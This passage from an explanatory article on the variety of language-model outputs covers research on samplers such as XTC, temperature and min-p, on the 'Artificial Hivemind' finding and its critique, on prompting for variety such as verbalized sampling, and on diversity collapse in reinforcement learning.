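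XTC's clearest advantage over temperature is in following instructions. Weidmann and colleagues gave Llama 3.3 70B a test that checks whether an answer obeys explicit requirements. The model passed 81.2% of the time without XTC and 79.5% with medium XTC. A temperature of 1.15, which raised lexical diversity by about as much as medium XTC, lowered the pass rate to 72.4%. But medium XTC is applied at only half the steps where it could be (ρ = 0.5), whereas the human raters judged texts written with ρ = 1, so nobody has measured how the version that readers preferred performs on this test.

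The rule is also unsuited to tasks that need exact output. Code results became significantly worse once ρ exceeded 0.15, and the limit for extracting structured data was 0.20. The method's own developers, two of whom also worked on min-p, produced all the results, using quantised open models.

### When every answer has the same idea

All samplers adjust the model's probabilities, and in a post-trained model those probabilities often favour one idea. Suppose a chat model is writing a metaphor about time and, at the token that decides the comparison, gives "river" a probability of 0.98 and "thief" 0.02. A temperature of 1.5 lowers "river" to 0.93, and a temperature of 2 lowers it only to 0.88. Nucleus sampling with p = 0.9 removes "thief", which raises "river" to 1. Temperature also affects every other token in the text, so a value high enough to make "thief" common could make the surrounding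 sentence incoherent.

West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, compared models before and after post-training on tasks that reward unpredictability, including generating random numbers, playing games such as rock-paper-scissors and hide-and-seek, and creative writing. The base models did consistently better. The post-trained models generated "7" more often than other numbers, became almost fully predictable in some game positions, and produced writing that was pleasant at the expense of originality. Models with better scores on common benchmarks tended to do worse on these tasks.

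A narrow range of answers is a loss only if the source material was more varied. *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* (Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran, 2024) compares the two using 742 books with ten Goodreads reviews each, which were very likely in the models' training data. Five models wrote up to ten reviews per book for each setting. The average sentiment of the human reviews for each book ranged from 0 to 1. The reviews by Llama 2's chat model averaged above 0.85 for nearly every book, including books that readers had disliked.

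Wu and colleagues tried temperatures from 0.5 to 1.5, nucleus sampling with p from 0.90 to 1.00, and a temperature that started at 10 and fell to 1.2 over the first 50 tokens. They also tried prompts that asked for a review in the manner of a named person. None of these changes was enough to restore the variety of the source, and they suspect that post-training is the cause. Their method may have made the samplers look weaker than they are, because they used perplexity to identify and discard low-quality generated reviews, which could have removed some of the most unusual texts generated at high temperatures.

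Less variety can also be an improvement. GPT-4's correct solutions to programming problems used a smaller range of algorithms than human ones, but the models' code was more often correct and efficient than the human code.

### How strong is the evidence for a hivemind?

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) measured how similar a model's answers are when it responds to the same open-ended request many times. They chose 100 requests from a collection of 26,000 that people had sent to a chatbot, and had each model answer every request 50 times at a temperature of 1 and p = 0.9. Their main results cover 25 models. In 79% of cases, a model's 50 answers to one request had an average similarity above 0.8, where 1 means identical. With min-p and a temperature of 2, the figure was still 61.2%.

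Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto for a self-help page, word for word: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." When asked for a metaphor about time, the 25 models mostly compared it to a river, and Jiang and colleagues describe a smaller group of answers about a weaver.

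Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), a team that includes two of min-p's critics, re-examined these results in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* They repeated the metaphor test on 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, with 50 answers from each. A river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 answers. The weaver appeared in 13.6%, behind a sculptor and a pickpocket, and many rarer comparisons followed. The answers did concentrate on one idea, but they did not form two groups as originally described. Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 topics the team tried, which makes it a favourable example for the original claim.

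Their more serious objection is that Jiang and colleagues used too low a reference point, the similarity of about 0.11 between answers to different requests. Answers to the same request share a subject, a format and much of their vocabulary, so they will be more similar than that even when their ideas differ. Schaeffer and colleagues measured pairs of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The typical similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of the pairs exceeded 0.8.

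The original answers still exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as these pairs, so part of the effect remains. Nobody knows how much of it is specific to language models, because neither team has usable human answers to the same requests. Schaeffer and colleagues collected a small human sample but suspected that most of the submissions came from language models. Human answers might also concentrate on comparing time to a river, since people have used that metaphor since antiquity.

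Both teams used p = 0.9 as their standard setting, so the rates they report apply to these models under truncation and could be lower under pure sampling.

### Asking for variety in the prompt

Jiang and colleagues argue that relying on decoding methods alone puts too much of the burden on users and that developers should also address the problem in training. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that the failure of one sampler is weak evidence about other easy remedies, especially when that sampler is min-p. They tried five new wordings of the metaphor request on the same 15 models and 12 topics. One told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery, and another told it to work out what most language models would write and then write something else.

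Every wording made the answers more varied by most embedding measures. A labelling model also grouped the answers by idea. With the strongest wordings, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers the model could group. However, the share of answers it could not group rose from 20% to around 40%, and the number of different ideas did not rise significantly. Some of the extra variety may therefore be in the phrasing more than in the ideas.

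The time metaphors suggest that asking for several options at once may work better. Of the 750 answers, 132 listed several metaphors instead of one, and 26 of the 37 different comparisons appeared only in those lists. Of the answers that gave a single metaphor, 85.1% compared time to a river. The models could produce alternatives but rarely chose one when they gave only one metaphor.

If a model picks the river metaphor 80% of the time, five separate requests have a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of all returning it. A single request for five different metaphors allows at most one river.

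In verbalized sampling, the prompt asks a model for several answers and the probability of each. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example "Generate 5 jokes about coffee and their corresponding probabilities." The user or a program then draws one joke at random according to those probabilities. The guide attributes the lack of variety in models' answers to a bias in post-training data, because people who compare answers tend to prefer familiar text.

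Asking for a list of answers seems to matter more than asking for their probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compares verbalized sampling with a plain request for many answers to simple questions, and scores how well the lists cover the possible answers. With up to 50 answers, the plain request scored 88.6% on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 89.8% on GPT-4o. The original verbalized-sampling prompt scored 79.2% on Llama and 68.6% on GPT-4o. A version adapted to resemble the plain request scored 89.8% on Llama, slightly better than the plain request, and 84.3% on GPT-4o, which was worse.

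Drawing from a list also can't produce more variety than the list contains. If a model gives everyone the same five jokes, a random draw spreads users over only those five. Even so, on closed models that reject temperature and truncation settings, the wording of the request is the main control users still have.

Variety also matters for reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trying different solutions and receiving rewards for the good ones. According to *PRISM* (2026), once the model's attempts become variants of one solution, the rewards carry little new information and progress stalls. The paper's proposed method gives the model several correct ways of answering and a control for choosing among them during sampling. In mathematics and code, this kept the attempts varied during training, whereas models prepared in the standard way collapsed onto a few approaches.
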